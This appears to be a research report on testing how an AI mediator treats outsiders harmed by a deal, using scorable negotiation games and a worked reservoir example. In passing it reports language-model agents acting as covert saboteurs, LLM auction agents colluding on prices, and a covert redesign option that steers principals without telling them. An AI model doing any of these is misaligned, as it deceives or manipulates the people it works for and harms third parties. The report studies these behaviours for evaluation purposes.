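# Testing how an AI mediator should treat outsiders harmed by a deal: negotiation games, Diplomacy and simulated stakeholders

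## The mediator's choice and the kinds of test available

*Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) distinguishes negotiation, in which the parties deal with each other directly, from mediation, in which a neutral helper supports the talks. An AI mediator is software, now usually a large language model with some tools, that does part or all of the helper's work, such as summarizing positions, suggesting trades and drafting text. Much of the research on these systems concerns how well they serve the negotiating parties. But an agreement that suits two governments can harm a third, and a mediator that has seen both sides' papers may notice the harm before any outsider does. It then has to choose what to do, and carrying on as before is one of the options.

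In November 2025 the press obtained a 28-point plan for ending the war in Ukraine. Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and an envoy for Vladimir Putin, had spent three days in Miami with the American envoy Steve Witkoff. According to To Vima's *Κίριλ Ντμιτρίεφ* (2025), a Greek newspaper profile of Dmitriev, the plan largely followed Russian positions, with Ukraine giving up territory and drastically shrinking its army. President Volodymyr Zelensky was handed a finished deal to sign. After Ukraine had its say, the plan shrank to 22 points, and Donald Trump remarked that the original had been too favourable to Russia, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Bloomberg*, a Moldovan article on the quarrel over who had written the plan.

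The principals are the two states that make the deal, in this case the United States and Russia. The term comes from research on AI assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) defines a principal as a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. An outsider is a state or group that the agreement affects but that takes no part in the negotiations. This report avoids the usual phrase, "third party", because Mathen and Sharma and many others use it for the mediator. Ukraine did not fit the definition of an outsider neatly, because the plan needed its signature. Most outsiders cannot block a deal by refusing to sign. For example, two upstream neighbours can agree on a dam without the signature of the country at the mouth of the river.

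The outsider's loss is an externality, a harm or benefit that an agreement places on someone who did not agree to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and lists the usual remedies, which are liability after the harm and regulation before it. Both require an authority above the parties, which states mostly lack. That is a large part of why the mediator's own conduct is worth studying.

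A party's no-deal value is what it gets if there is no agreement, and so the least it will accept. For example, a government that expects to do well by fighting on will turn down terms that a desperate one would take.

### Four things a mediator can do

A mediator policy is a fixed rule for what the mediator does when it expects a deal to harm an outsider. The baseline is silent assistance, in which the mediator helps the principals as well as it can and ignores the outsider. This is defensible because governments, rather than their helpers, are responsible for what they sign, and because a mediator that polices its clients may soon lose them. But a mediator graded only on whether its principals settle can get a perfect score for a deal that harms an outsider. In KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 NPR story, the German policy researcher Stefan Heumann brought up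 such a deal, the Munich agreement of 1938, which was seen as de-escalation at the time and handed part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany.

A mediator that refuses stops helping with the harmful deal. It may leave the whole negotiation or only decline to draft the harmful clause, with or without giving reasons. A refusal that comes with reasons also tells the principals about the harm, so an experiment that measures refusal by itself needs a version in which the mediator withdraws and says nothing more. *Treaty-Following AI* makes a related proposal, that states' AI agents should carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. This rule would miss the many deals that harm an outsider without breaking any treaty.

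One objection to refusing is that the principals can reach a deal without the mediator. Two foreign ministries have their own lawyers and can use a different AI model. If they sign the same text a week later, the outsider has gained nothing and has lost the only participant who was paying attention to its interests. The value of a refusal therefore depends mostly on the unaided agreement rate, which is how often the principals reach a deal without the mediator. If the refusal does make the talks collapse, the outsider may be left next door to a war that the flawed deal would have ended.

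The effect of disclosing the harm depends heavily on whom the mediator tells. If it tells only the principals, it keeps their confidence and gives them a chance to think again. This can help when the damage is indirect or technical, as with water flows or diverted trade. It would have been pointless in Miami, where both envoys already understood what ceding territory means for the country that cedes it. Telling the outsider is a much bigger step, because the outsider can then protest, offer something in exchange or threaten to make the deal worse for the principals. The value of the warning depends on the outsider's leverage, meaning how much it can hurt the principals once it knows. Publication goes further and brings in voters, allies and the press. It is also hard to take back, and it may commit the principals in public to a position they would have dropped in private.

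The Ukraine plan roughly illustrates the public variant, since the text leaked and the terms then changed. It is weak evidence because the leak was not a mediator's policy, much else happened in those weeks, and nobody knows how the plan would have developed if it had stayed secret.

Disclosing information to outsiders also harms later negotiations, because parties will share fewer secrets with a mediator known to do it. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose central worries about adopting AI included trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The closest existing debate is about whistleblowing by AI systems, the subject of *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026). But whistleblowing normally concerns wrongdoing, and a treaty that impoverishes a neighbour may be lawful.

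Redesigning means proposing a different deal that harms the outsider less. The mediator might drop a clause, delay it, add compensation, or trade it against something the principals care about more. This can satisfy everyone, but only if some alternative hurts the outsider less and still gives both principals more than their no-deal values. Otherwise, the mediator has to fall back on one of the other policies. It also needs to know what the outsider wants, and the outsider is not there to ask. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews one party before the joint session, and its designers acknowledge that it cannot, by itself, find trades that depend on the other side's preferences. The same difficulty is worse with an outsider whom nobody interviews.

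The mediator can redesign a deal openly or covertly. If it says that it is changing the text to spare the outsider, it also discloses the harm to the principals. It can instead present the new text simply as a better deal. This covert approach may get more signatures, but it steers the principals towards an end they never chose, and if they find out, they may trust the mediator less than if it had refused.

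AI developers already give their models general guidance on such conflicts. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which likens the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Under this guidance, harm that the model causes directly is generally worse than harm it facilitates through someone else's free choice, uninstructed acts face a higher standard than instructed ones, and unhelpfulness has its own drawbacks. In treaty talks, these considerations favor different responses. The principals choose freely to sign, so the mediator only facilitates the harm, which weakens the case for refusing. Writing to the outsider unasked is an uninstructed act, so it needs a stronger justification than warning the principals would. The contractor most resembles a mediator who redesigns the deal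 to protect outsiders and refuses only if the principals insist on removing that protection.

### AI in peace and treaty talks so far

Dmitriev, the Russian envoy from the Miami talks, now recommends AI for drafting agreements. According to *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, he described his approach at the AI Journey conference on 27 November 2026. It involves giving a model the outline of a diplomatic agreement, letting it comment, and then asking how the text could better reflect Russia's stance and address its concerns. Azernews' *Dmitriev* adds that he called the human role "extremely important" and thought that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world".

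News outlets disagree on how much he admitted to. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN reports that he used AI in his own preparations, while the Romanian outlet Gândul says he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used it in the talks with Washington. The words TASS quotes fit Gândul's reading better. On either reading, he described an assistant for one side. His follow-up question to the model is about Russia's interests, and nothing in the routine would prompt the model to assess who else the text might hurt.

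Work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comes closer to a mediator's view of all the parties. Its Futures Lab, with Pentagon funding according to KIOS, runs a project on the Ukraine negotiations built around a peace-agreement simulator. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes the method. The team used AI to sift published peace proposals and settled on 20 possible provisions, covering territory, security, economics and justice. Experts then scored each provision from 0 to 10, once for how well it satisfies a given stakeholder and once for how willing that stakeholder is to bargain over it. A user assembles a draft from the 20 provisions and sees whether any stakeholder's satisfaction falls below a minimum, which the team derived from that stakeholder's alternative to a negotiated agreement (its no-deal value). If so, an optimisation button highlights provisions that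 might repair the draft.

That button can redesign a deal in a small way, but only for the four parties on the list: Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe (the EU and the UK together). Moldova and the countries that buy Ukrainian grain have no score, so a draft could ruin any of them without changing the chart.

In an earlier experiment from the same lab, a language model wrote the drafts. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025), Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen gave a model 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible Ukraine talks, then asked it for a minimal, a moderate and a comprehensive settlement. The comprehensive one included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. Reynolds and Jensen, rather than the model, noticed that some might find its terms unfavourable to Ukraine, and they prompted the model for an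 alternative. They also criticised the emerging idea of a bargain between Moscow and Washington that put pressure on Kyiv, nine months before the 28-point plan appeared. In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, the lab compared the plan's provisions with the earlier expert surveys.

Other sources describe AI as helping human mediators. Atalan and colleagues want AI to support workflows that mediators control, and they recommend building evaluations specific to mediation. Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* likewise describes most current tools for ordinary civil disputes as assistants to trained mediators. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that technology can support mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends (Arcia, 2026, *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos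 de paz*). He also thought it could widen public participation in peace processes (Yeni Şafak, *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*). This second point may matter more for outsiders, since a mediator that can consult thousands of people has less justification for guessing what they want.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers can't run the same peace conference four times with four mediator policies, so they have to compare the policies using substitutes. One is the scorable game, a negotiation exercise in which every possible deal has a known point score for every party. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) proposed such games as a test for language models, and researchers still build on them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents play repeatedly while one of them secretly prefers no agreement. Researchers can quantify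 a deal's externality by also giving an absent party a score for it.

Another setting is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, make promises that nobody enforces, and then all move at once. Two players often make a pact against a third, so the game produces harm to outsiders without an experimenter scripting it, and the victim can retaliate on later turns.

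The remaining kind of test uses simulated stakeholders, which are language models that an experimenter instructs to negotiate as a given state, ministry or interest group. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations with several parties and issues. These simulations can include arguments, red lines and domestic politics that a points table leaves out, but they rely on the models to play their parts believably.

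As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare refusing, disclosing and redesigning as responses by an AI mediator whose principals are about to harm an outsider. Studies with other aims provide partial evidence. For instance, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators suggest trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators do. Redesigning a deal relies on that skill, but the study counted points only for a buyer and a seller.

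Other experiments have a victim but no mediator. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, language models in an auction colluded for mutual gain. A separate model rated the transcripts for illegality, and the share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the results show that AI negotiators can reach harmful deals on their own, so experimenters do not always have to script one.

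The closest study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in 110 computer-generated layouts and measured empowerment, meaning roughly how much control each had over its surroundings. An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the two, weighted equally, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

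This is closer to redesign than to the other policies, because the assistant keeps helping but picks different actions. It involved no bargaining between principals, and the assistant could neither withdraw nor warn anyone. The assistant also knew what actions were open to the bystander, which a mediator between states will seldom know. Even with that advantage, giving the bystander's interests the same weight as the user's made a measurable difference only about half the time.

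## A scorable negotiation game with an absent party

To compare mediator policies, an experimenter has to know how much each possible deal would hurt the outsider. With a real treaty, nobody knows this until years later, and even then people argue about it. In a scorable game, the experimenter sets these losses before the negotiation starts. The best-known version for language models comes from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. It needs several changes before it can test how a mediator treats outsiders, some of them to address weaknesses that researchers found when they reran it.

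### The six-party game

The game is adapted from HarborCo, a classroom negotiation exercise. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with a ministry that would pay part of the cost, the city's governor, the local workers' union, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, and the neighbouring cities, which expect to lose tourists. They must settle five issues: the size of the government grant, whether to build on land or out at sea, how much environmental damage to allow, how much compensation the neighbouring cities receive, and how many of the jobs go to union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

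Every party has a secret score sheet with a maximum of 100 points, and a minimum score below which it must turn a deal down. The party also gets this minimum, its no-deal value, if the talks fail. The neighbouring cities, for example, have a minimum of 31. They score 60 points for the full £400 million of compensation and 0 for none. They care a little about the grant, the jobs and the location, and not at all about the environment.

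A copy of a language model plays each party. Eventix opens with the deal it likes best, the parties take 24 turns to argue and suggest alternatives, and Eventix then makes a final proposal. The proposal passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto. The designers set the scores so that about 55 of the 720 deals would pass. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, found a bug in the code and counted 77, but a later recount gave 55 again.

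In the original experiments, GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81% of games and GPT-3.5 agents in 20%. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, later recounted the results and also ran the game on two small open models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Those models reached passing deals in 90% and 95% of games, so the basic version can no longer be used to distinguish between strong negotiators.

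What matters more for outsiders is how often a deal passes with a loser, meaning a party left worse off than with no deal. This can happen because five parties can outvote the sixth. GPT-4 agents found a deal that satisfied all six in only 33% of games and passed a deal with a loser in another 48%. The two DeepSeek-based models passed a deal with a loser in 40% and 25% of games. The game explains much of this, since 43 of the 55 passing deals have a loser, and agents who picked among them at random would choose one of those 78% of the time. All three models did better than that. But Eventix also had a reason to include everyone, because it got a ten-point bonus for unanimity, and two states dividing up a river have no such bonus.

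The designers also tried variants with a greedy agent, which seeks as many points as it can get, and with a saboteur, which prefers that the talks fail. The saboteur's instructions were to isolate one party by pushing deals that this party would hate and the others might like. With GPT-4, a greedy Eventix cut the success rate from 81% to 27%, and a saboteur with a named target cut it to 58%. The target also got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked especially well when the saboteur wanted the same things as the two veto holders, because the three then formed a coalition.

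Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the target lost points with other models too, but the agreement rate did not fall. For instance, GPT-4o mini reached passing deals in 70% of games with a targeted saboteur and in 55% without one. An experimenter who watched only the agreement rate would have thought the talks were going well.

### Taking away a seat

The experimenter can turn this into a test of policies towards outsiders by giving one party a score but no seat and no vote. The software can already do part of this. In some of the original runs, the designers left out players but kept the story and issues the same, and GPT-4's rate of unanimous agreement rose from 33% with six players to 90% with three. The Green Alliance was missing from all of these smaller games, which made it an outsider. The paper gives only the agreement rate among the parties present, and nobody seems to have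 checked how the deals affected the seals and whales.

The neighbouring cities seem a natural choice for the absent party because they already object to a side effect of someone else's project, but the experimenter has to write new scores so that the deals most attractive to the principals clearly hurt them. Suppose the principals are Eventix and the ministry, and they choose the deal with the highest combined score. On the published score sheets, Eventix gets 67 points, the ministry gets 92, and the cities get 32, one point above their minimum. Because the ministry favours moderate compensation, this deal barely harms the cities, and a mediator would have nothing to act on. If the principals drop the compensation, their scores are more even, with 75 for Eventix and 80 for the ministry, but the cities fall to 17. Whether the cities suffer therefore depends on how the principals split their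 gains, which is a poor basis for a test.

The voting rule must also change. García and colleagues point out that the agents in the original game never vote. The software counts a party as accepting any final proposal that meets its minimum, so Eventix alone makes the decisions. A test of redesign should find out whether principals who have seen a richer deal will accept a milder one, but this rule would assume the answer.

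They may well hold out. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where agents do vote on each proposal, agents instructed to bargain hard rejected most of the offers that beat their own no-deal values, 72% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% with Grok 4.1 Fast. Other models were too willing to agree. GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode agreed in 99.5% of games, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which someone accepted less than its minimum, was 67.8%. With models like that, redesign would look far easier than it is, because the principals would sign almost anything. The rate was 14.7% with the reasoning version and only 0.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of model can prevent most of the problem. The software could also block votes for deals below a party's minimum.

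The game's public description also needs to be written carefully, because it can reveal the parties' interests. García and colleagues had a single copy of GPT-4o mini play Eventix without talking to the other parties, and it proposed a passing deal in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 of 10 when all six parties negotiated. The description states that the cities want compensation and that the environmental group fears for the wildlife, so the model could guess the rest. This partly suits a test with an absent party, since a real mediator would also have to work out the outsider's interests from public documents. But if the description reveals everything, the mediator's estimate of the harm will be unrealistically accurate.

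In the original paper, GPT-4 agents correctly guessed the other parties' preferred options 61% of the time before any discussion. Current models probably do better, but an experimenter can make the task as hard as needed by cutting the description.

Finally, the game needs a mediator, which the original lacks. The mediator is an extra agent with no score and no vote that talks to both principals and may see their score sheets. If it sees them, it can redesign the deal largely by arithmetic. Otherwise it has to ask the principals, who may exaggerate. The experimenter also has to distinguish deliberate disclosures from accidental ones. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most of the apparent leaks of secret information in their runs came from formatting errors that made the software show an agent's private notes to everyone. The same kind of error could cause a mediator that is supposed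 to assist silently to tip off the outsider, which would spoil the comparison.

These tests need more than one scenario. Mistral-Small reached passing deals in 80% of basic games but in none of the games in another of the original scenarios, where Qwen2.5-72B reached them in 80%. The scenarios were also less varied than they looked. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated ten new ones from the designers' own instructions, all ten were about construction projects.

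### The policies as rules

Under every policy, the mediator first predicts which deal the principals are likely to reach and estimates the outsider's loss, which is the outsider's no-deal value minus its score under that deal. It then compares the estimate with the harm cap, the largest outsider loss that the policy tolerates. If the estimate is within the cap, the mediator helps the principals. If the estimate is above the cap, the mediator keeps helping without mentioning the loss under silent assistance, stops helping under refusal, and reports the estimated loss while continuing to help under disclosure.

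For redesign, the mediator considers only deals that give both principals at least their no-deal values and keep the outsider's estimated loss within the cap. It proposes the one with the highest joint score for the principals. If no deal qualifies, it uses a fallback the experimenter fixed beforehand.

Redesign picks the deal *d* that maximises *a*(*d*) + *b*(*d*), subject to *a*(*d*) ≥ *a*₀, *b*(*d*) ≥ *b*₀ and *L*(*d*) ≤ *h*. Here *a* and *b* are the principals' scores, *a*₀ and *b*₀ are their no-deal values, *L* is the estimated loss and *h* is the harm cap.

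The outsider's interests count only through the cap on harm, so the mediator makes no effort to reduce the harm further once a deal is within the cap. This suits a mediator that works for the principals, but someone has to choose the cap, and no calculation can determine it. Adding the principals' scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both, which a common maximum of 100 does not guarantee.

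### A reservoir and a downstream neighbour

The example that follows is this report's own invention and does not come from any published experiment. States A and B are negotiating over a reservoir on a river that they share. State C lies downstream and has no seat. A and B have to decide how many years to take to fill the reservoir, since water that stays behind the dam doesn't reach C. They also have to decide how much water to release in a drought. Their options have these scores:

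| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in 3 years | 50 | 40 | −60 |
| Fill in 5 years | 40 | 34 | −20 |
| Fill in 8 years | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| No drought release | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Partial drought release | 25 | 28 | −5 |
| Full drought release | 10 | 12 | 0 |

The no-deal values are 46 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, so any negative score for C is a loss compared with no deal. The harm cap is 30. There are nine possible deals:

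| Filling time | Drought release | A | B | A + B | C | Acceptable to A and B | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | none | 80 | 70 | 150 | −90 | yes | no |
| 3 years | partial | 75 | 68 | 143 | −65 | yes | no |
| 3 years | full | 60 | 52 | 112 | −60 | yes | no |
| 5 years | none | 70 | 64 | 134 | −50 | yes | no |
| 5 years | partial | 65 | 62 | 127 | −25 | yes | yes |
| 5 years | full | 50 | 46 | 96 | −20 | yes | yes |
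| 8 years | none | 50 | 45 | 95 | −30 | yes | yes |
| 8 years | partial | 45 | 43 | 88 | −5 | no | yes |
| 8 years | full | 30 | 27 | 57 | 0 | no | yes |

Under silent assistance, A and B fill the reservoir in three years and release nothing in a drought. This is the best deal for each of them. A scores 80 points and B scores 70, while C loses 90.

Redesign leads to five years with a partial release. The principals get 65 and 62, and C loses 25. A gives up 15 points and B gives up 8, while C's loss shrinks by 65. Eight years with no release would also meet the cap and be acceptable to both principals, but it is worse for all three states than the deal the rule selects. A mediator that proposed it would protect C but do its job badly, so a test should record both whether the redesigned deal meets the cap and how good it is.

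If the mediator refuses and the talks then collapse, A scores 46, B scores 40 and C scores 0. If the principals reach the harmful deal unaided half of the time, the expected scores after a refusal are 63 for A, 55 for B and −45 for C, and all three states would have done better with the redesigned deal. C does better under refusal only if the principals reach the harmful deal unaided less than 28% of the time (25 divided by 90).

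The existing games have no mediator, and their results suggest that language models can reach agreement without one much more often than that. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in about 95% of games even with a saboteur among the five parties. At that rate, refusal would leave C with an expected loss of more than 85 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed in fewer than half of their games, and neither result is much evidence of how foreign ministries would behave.

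This comparison favors redesign because it assumes that the principals sign the milder deal. They could instead ignore it and conclude the harmful one by themselves. If they did so half of the time, C's expected loss would be 57.5 under redesign, compared with 45 if they did so half of the time after a refusal. Redesign does worse at equal rates because C still loses 25 when it succeeds, whereas C loses nothing when refusal succeeds. Redesign therefore protects C better only if the offer of a decent deal makes the principals less likely to conclude the harmful one by themselves. If they do so half of the time after a refusal, they would have to do so less than about 31% of the time after redesign. That seems plausible, since a government that can already get 65 points has less reason to start again without help, but an experiment should measure both rates.

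Telling only the principals about the harm changes nothing in this game, because their scores don't depend on what happens to C. Human negotiators often care somewhat about outsiders. If A weighted each point of C's loss about a quarter as much as one of its own points, it would prefer the redesigned deal. B would need a weight of only an eighth.

Telling C that it is about to lose 90 points changes nothing either if C has no leverage. Suppose instead that C can impose a penalty of some number of points on each principal, perhaps by closing a trade route or persuading a bank not to finance the dam, and that it does this only if the deal exceeds the cap. B prefers the milder deal once the penalty exceeds 8 points, and A once it exceeds 15. If the penalty is above 15, disclosure leads to the same result as redesign. If it is between 8 and 15, only B prefers the milder deal, so warning C may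 start a quarrel between the mediator's own clients.

The result depends on C using its leverage selectively. If C punished the milder deal just as heavily, A and B would have no reason to switch to it.

C might also be able to pay. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) discusses the idea that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. The rights still determine who is harming whom, and so who pays. If A and B own the water, C has to buy the milder deal from them. It would need to offer just over 23 points' worth of money to cut its own loss by 65 points. If C has a right to the old flow, A and B must compensate it instead. The only deal that earns them enough is again five years with a partial release, which gains them 41 points over no deal and costs C 25. Both calculations assume that a point is worth the same amount of money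 to everyone and that C knows about the talks. In this version, disclosure therefore helps C even if C can't hurt anyone.

The example leaves out two features that a test would need. A and B want the same thing on both issues. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, call such issues compatible, and contrast them with distributive issues, where one party's gain is the other's loss. The only conflict is with C, so A and B have nothing to bargain about. Adding a distributive issue, such as how to share the electricity, would give them something to negotiate. The mediator could then also offer A more electricity in return for filling the reservoir more slowly.

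The game also adds C's losses together, which is probably wrong for a river. In *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (2019), the downstream state's cost of getting clean water falls as the upstream state lets more through. A drought during a fast filling could therefore hurt C much more than the sum of the two scores suggests. Unlike C, the downstream state in that model takes part in the negotiation and can buy extra water from its neighbour.

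### What changes the ranking

The figures above depend on the harm cap, but any cap from 25 up to just under 50 selects the same redesigned deal. From 20 up to just under 25, the mediator must propose five years with a full release, which leaves A only four points above its no-deal value. Below 20, no deal is acceptable, because the next mildest one gives A 45 points when it needs 46. In this game, a rule that tolerates no harm therefore always uses its fallback rather than a redesigned deal.

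Errors in the estimate of C's loss matter more. If the mediator overestimates every loss by a quarter, it puts the loss from five years with a partial release at just over 31 and rules that deal out. It then proposes the full release, which takes 31 points from the principals combined and spares C only 5. If it underestimates every loss by 40%, it accepts five years with no release, and C loses 50. If it underestimates by two thirds, it puts the loss of 90 at 30 and never acts. Moderate errors affect redesign more than refusal or disclosure, because redesign also requires accurate estimates of the smaller losses. Refusal and disclosure depend only on whether C's loss from the original deal exceeds the cap, and 90 is well above it.

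The largest change comes from A's no-deal value. Suppose that A has found a site for a dam on another river, and that its no-deal value rises from 46 to 66. It will now accept only three of the nine deals, and the mildest of these, five years with no release, costs C 50. No acceptable deal is within the cap, so redesign is no longer available. The next table shows the scores of A, B and C, in that order, before and after the change:

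| Policy | A's no-deal value is 46 | A's no-deal value is 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assistance | 80, 70, −90 | 80, 70, −90 |
| Refuse, no unaided agreement | 46, 40, 0 | 66, 40, 0 |
| Refuse, unaided agreement rate of one half | 63, 55, −45 | 73, 55, −45 |
| Disclose to C, no leverage | 80, 70, −90 | 80, 70, −90 |
| Disclose to C, leverage of 20 points | 65, 62, −25 | 66, 40, 0 |
| Redesign | 65, 62, −25 | not available |

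A mediator with a softer rule could still propose five years with no release and cut C's loss from 90 to 50. Under the cap, it has to refuse or disclose. That might be the right outcome here because, if points are comparable between states, the three states together get 106 points from no deal, more than from any of the nine deals. With A's original no-deal value, the redesigned deal was the best for the three combined, at 102 points against 86.

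Disclosure with leverage used to move the principals to a milder deal. Now it makes A walk away, which leaves C unharmed and B with 40 points instead of 70. The unaided agreement rate would probably change too, because A now gains only 14 points from the harmful deal instead of 34 and may not pursue it alone. The table keeps the rate at one half for simplicity.

So no policy is best in general, even in a game with nine deals and no uncertainty about the scores. If an experiment ran only one version of the reservoir game, refusal, disclosure or redesign could look best, depending on numbers the experimenter chose with little thought. An experiment has to vary at least the outsider's leverage, how often the principals agree unaided, whether there is a milder deal both principals would accept, and the error in the mediator's estimate of the harm.

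The experimenter can easily set three of these by writing the leverage and the no-deal values into the score sheets and adding a known error to what the mediator sees. The unaided agreement rate is harder to set because it depends on what the principals do. The experimenter can measure it, for example, by running the same game with a mediator that drops out halfway. Giving the principals more or less time, or letting them bring in another mediator, can raise or lower the rate.

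### Deals that build up step by step

In the games so far, the outcome depends on one final package. Many real agreements instead consist of a series of smaller deals, each of which limits the next. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a game that works this way, after interviews with humanitarian negotiators. On each turn, one player chooses a partner, and the two can agree to a few new commitments, which they can't withdraw later. The commitments advance various goals, which each player may value positively, negatively or not at all. Players receive their points only at the end.

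Besides random games, the benchmark includes games based on a climate negotiation exercise in which participants played countries. A language model read their position papers and extracted what each country wanted, what it opposed and what it could offer. The resulting games have 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds.

Each of these small deals has two signatories and twenty outsiders. The benchmark reports the players' total gain compared with a game without negotiation, but not how each player fared, and the total can rise even when one country loses heavily. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues addressed this in the six-party game by reporting the lowest score of any party along with the sum.

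In some of the random games, even the group's total fell. When most goals harmed most players and their interests conflicted, one method of valuing deals left the group 186 points worse off than if nobody had negotiated, although both signatories to each deal had expected to end up no worse off. Some of this loss may come from signatories who misjudged their own interests and some from harm to the other players, but the published totals don't separate the two.

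One method from Benac and colleagues treats a harmful move as a credible threat only if none of the players carrying it out would lose by it. The same test would suit C's leverage. If closing the trade route also hurts C, A and B may decide that C is bluffing, and disclosure is then worth less than C's apparent leverage suggests.

The reservoir game would be harder for a mediator if A and B agreed to the deal in binding steps. Suppose they settle the filling time this year and the drought rule next year, and the mediator checks each clause separately against the cap of 30. C loses 20 from a five-year filling and another 30 from having no drought release, so each clause passes even though C loses 50 in total. The mediator would therefore have to keep a running total. It would also have to object to a three-year filling before A and B commit to it, because after that C would lose 60 even with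 a full drought release.

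## What people do when their bargain affects an outsider

The reservoir game assumed that A and B care only about their own scores. Most people care at least a little about others, and psychologists and economists have measured how much of that concern remains when two people make a deal that affects a third. Their experiments had no mediator, so they show what human principals do on their own. Researchers who simulate principals with language models can check their simulations against these results.

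Max Bazerman, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, uses the term parasitic value creation for deals in which the parties at the table gain by taking from people who are absent. An example that fits appears in *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In July 2021 the European Union accused Volkswagen and BMW of agreeing to delay technology for cleaner diesel exhaust. The companies saved money, while the public and competing manufacturers were left worse off. Filling the reservoir quickly is also parasitic, since A and B get their extra points from water that C loses.

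Outsiders also lose out for a duller reason, which is that negotiators overlook changes that would help them for free.

### When helping the outsider is free

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of neglect in four experiments with 458 students. The students played managers of a trading post who bargained with another post over eight goods, and their agreement also affected outsiders. In the second experiment, 31 pairs bargained face to face for 25 minutes. Each student had a table listing their own points and the outsiders' points for every possible settlement, but had to learn their partner's priorities by talking.

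The experimenters chose the points so that the students could help the outsiders without losing any points themselves. Stone and iron, for example, were each worth 280 points to whichever negotiator got all of it. If one took the stone and the other took the iron, each got 280 points, no matter who took which. But one of these two arrangements gave the outsiders 960 points in total and the other gave them 640. Splitting both goods in half also gave the negotiators 280 each, and gave the outsiders 800.

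Four of the goods worked like this, and the other four allowed similar trades that benefited the negotiators. The negotiators' joint total and the outsiders' total could each range from 2,400 to 3,040, and splitting every good down the middle would have produced 2,720 for each group. The actual pairs averaged 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the outsiders. Compared with an even split, they captured about 36% of the possible gain for themselves but only about 6% of the possible gain for the outsiders.

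Zhang and colleagues call this difference the proximity effect. It was large in this experiment (0.94 standard deviations), even though the outsiders' interests were easier to see. In the first experiment, an online exercise without a real partner, the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Across all four experiments combined, the gap between what negotiators achieved for themselves and for outsiders was about a tenth of the available gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 16%.

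The third experiment, with 105 pairs, compared outsiders who gained when the negotiators gained with outsiders who lost when the negotiators gained. The proximity effect disappeared when outsiders gained too. The combined score of everyone affected then averaged 4,524 when the useful trades were between the negotiators and 4,461 when those trades could only help outsiders, a difference that chance could explain. When outsiders lost as the negotiators gained, the averages were 4,471 and 4,173.

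The students also wrote a proposal every five minutes, and the experimenters scored how well the concessions matched the relevant priorities, on a scale from −16 to 16. When the trades could help only outsiders, the average score was 7.05 with aligned interests. It was 0.41 with opposed interests, meaning the students hardly traded on the outsiders' behalf.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student negotiators lacked motivation rather than ability, because they managed equally valuable trades when their interests aligned with the outsiders'. That is plausible, but the trades may also have been easier to spot in that case. For a mediator, the case that matters is when interests are opposed, because there is no harm to deal with when everyone gains.

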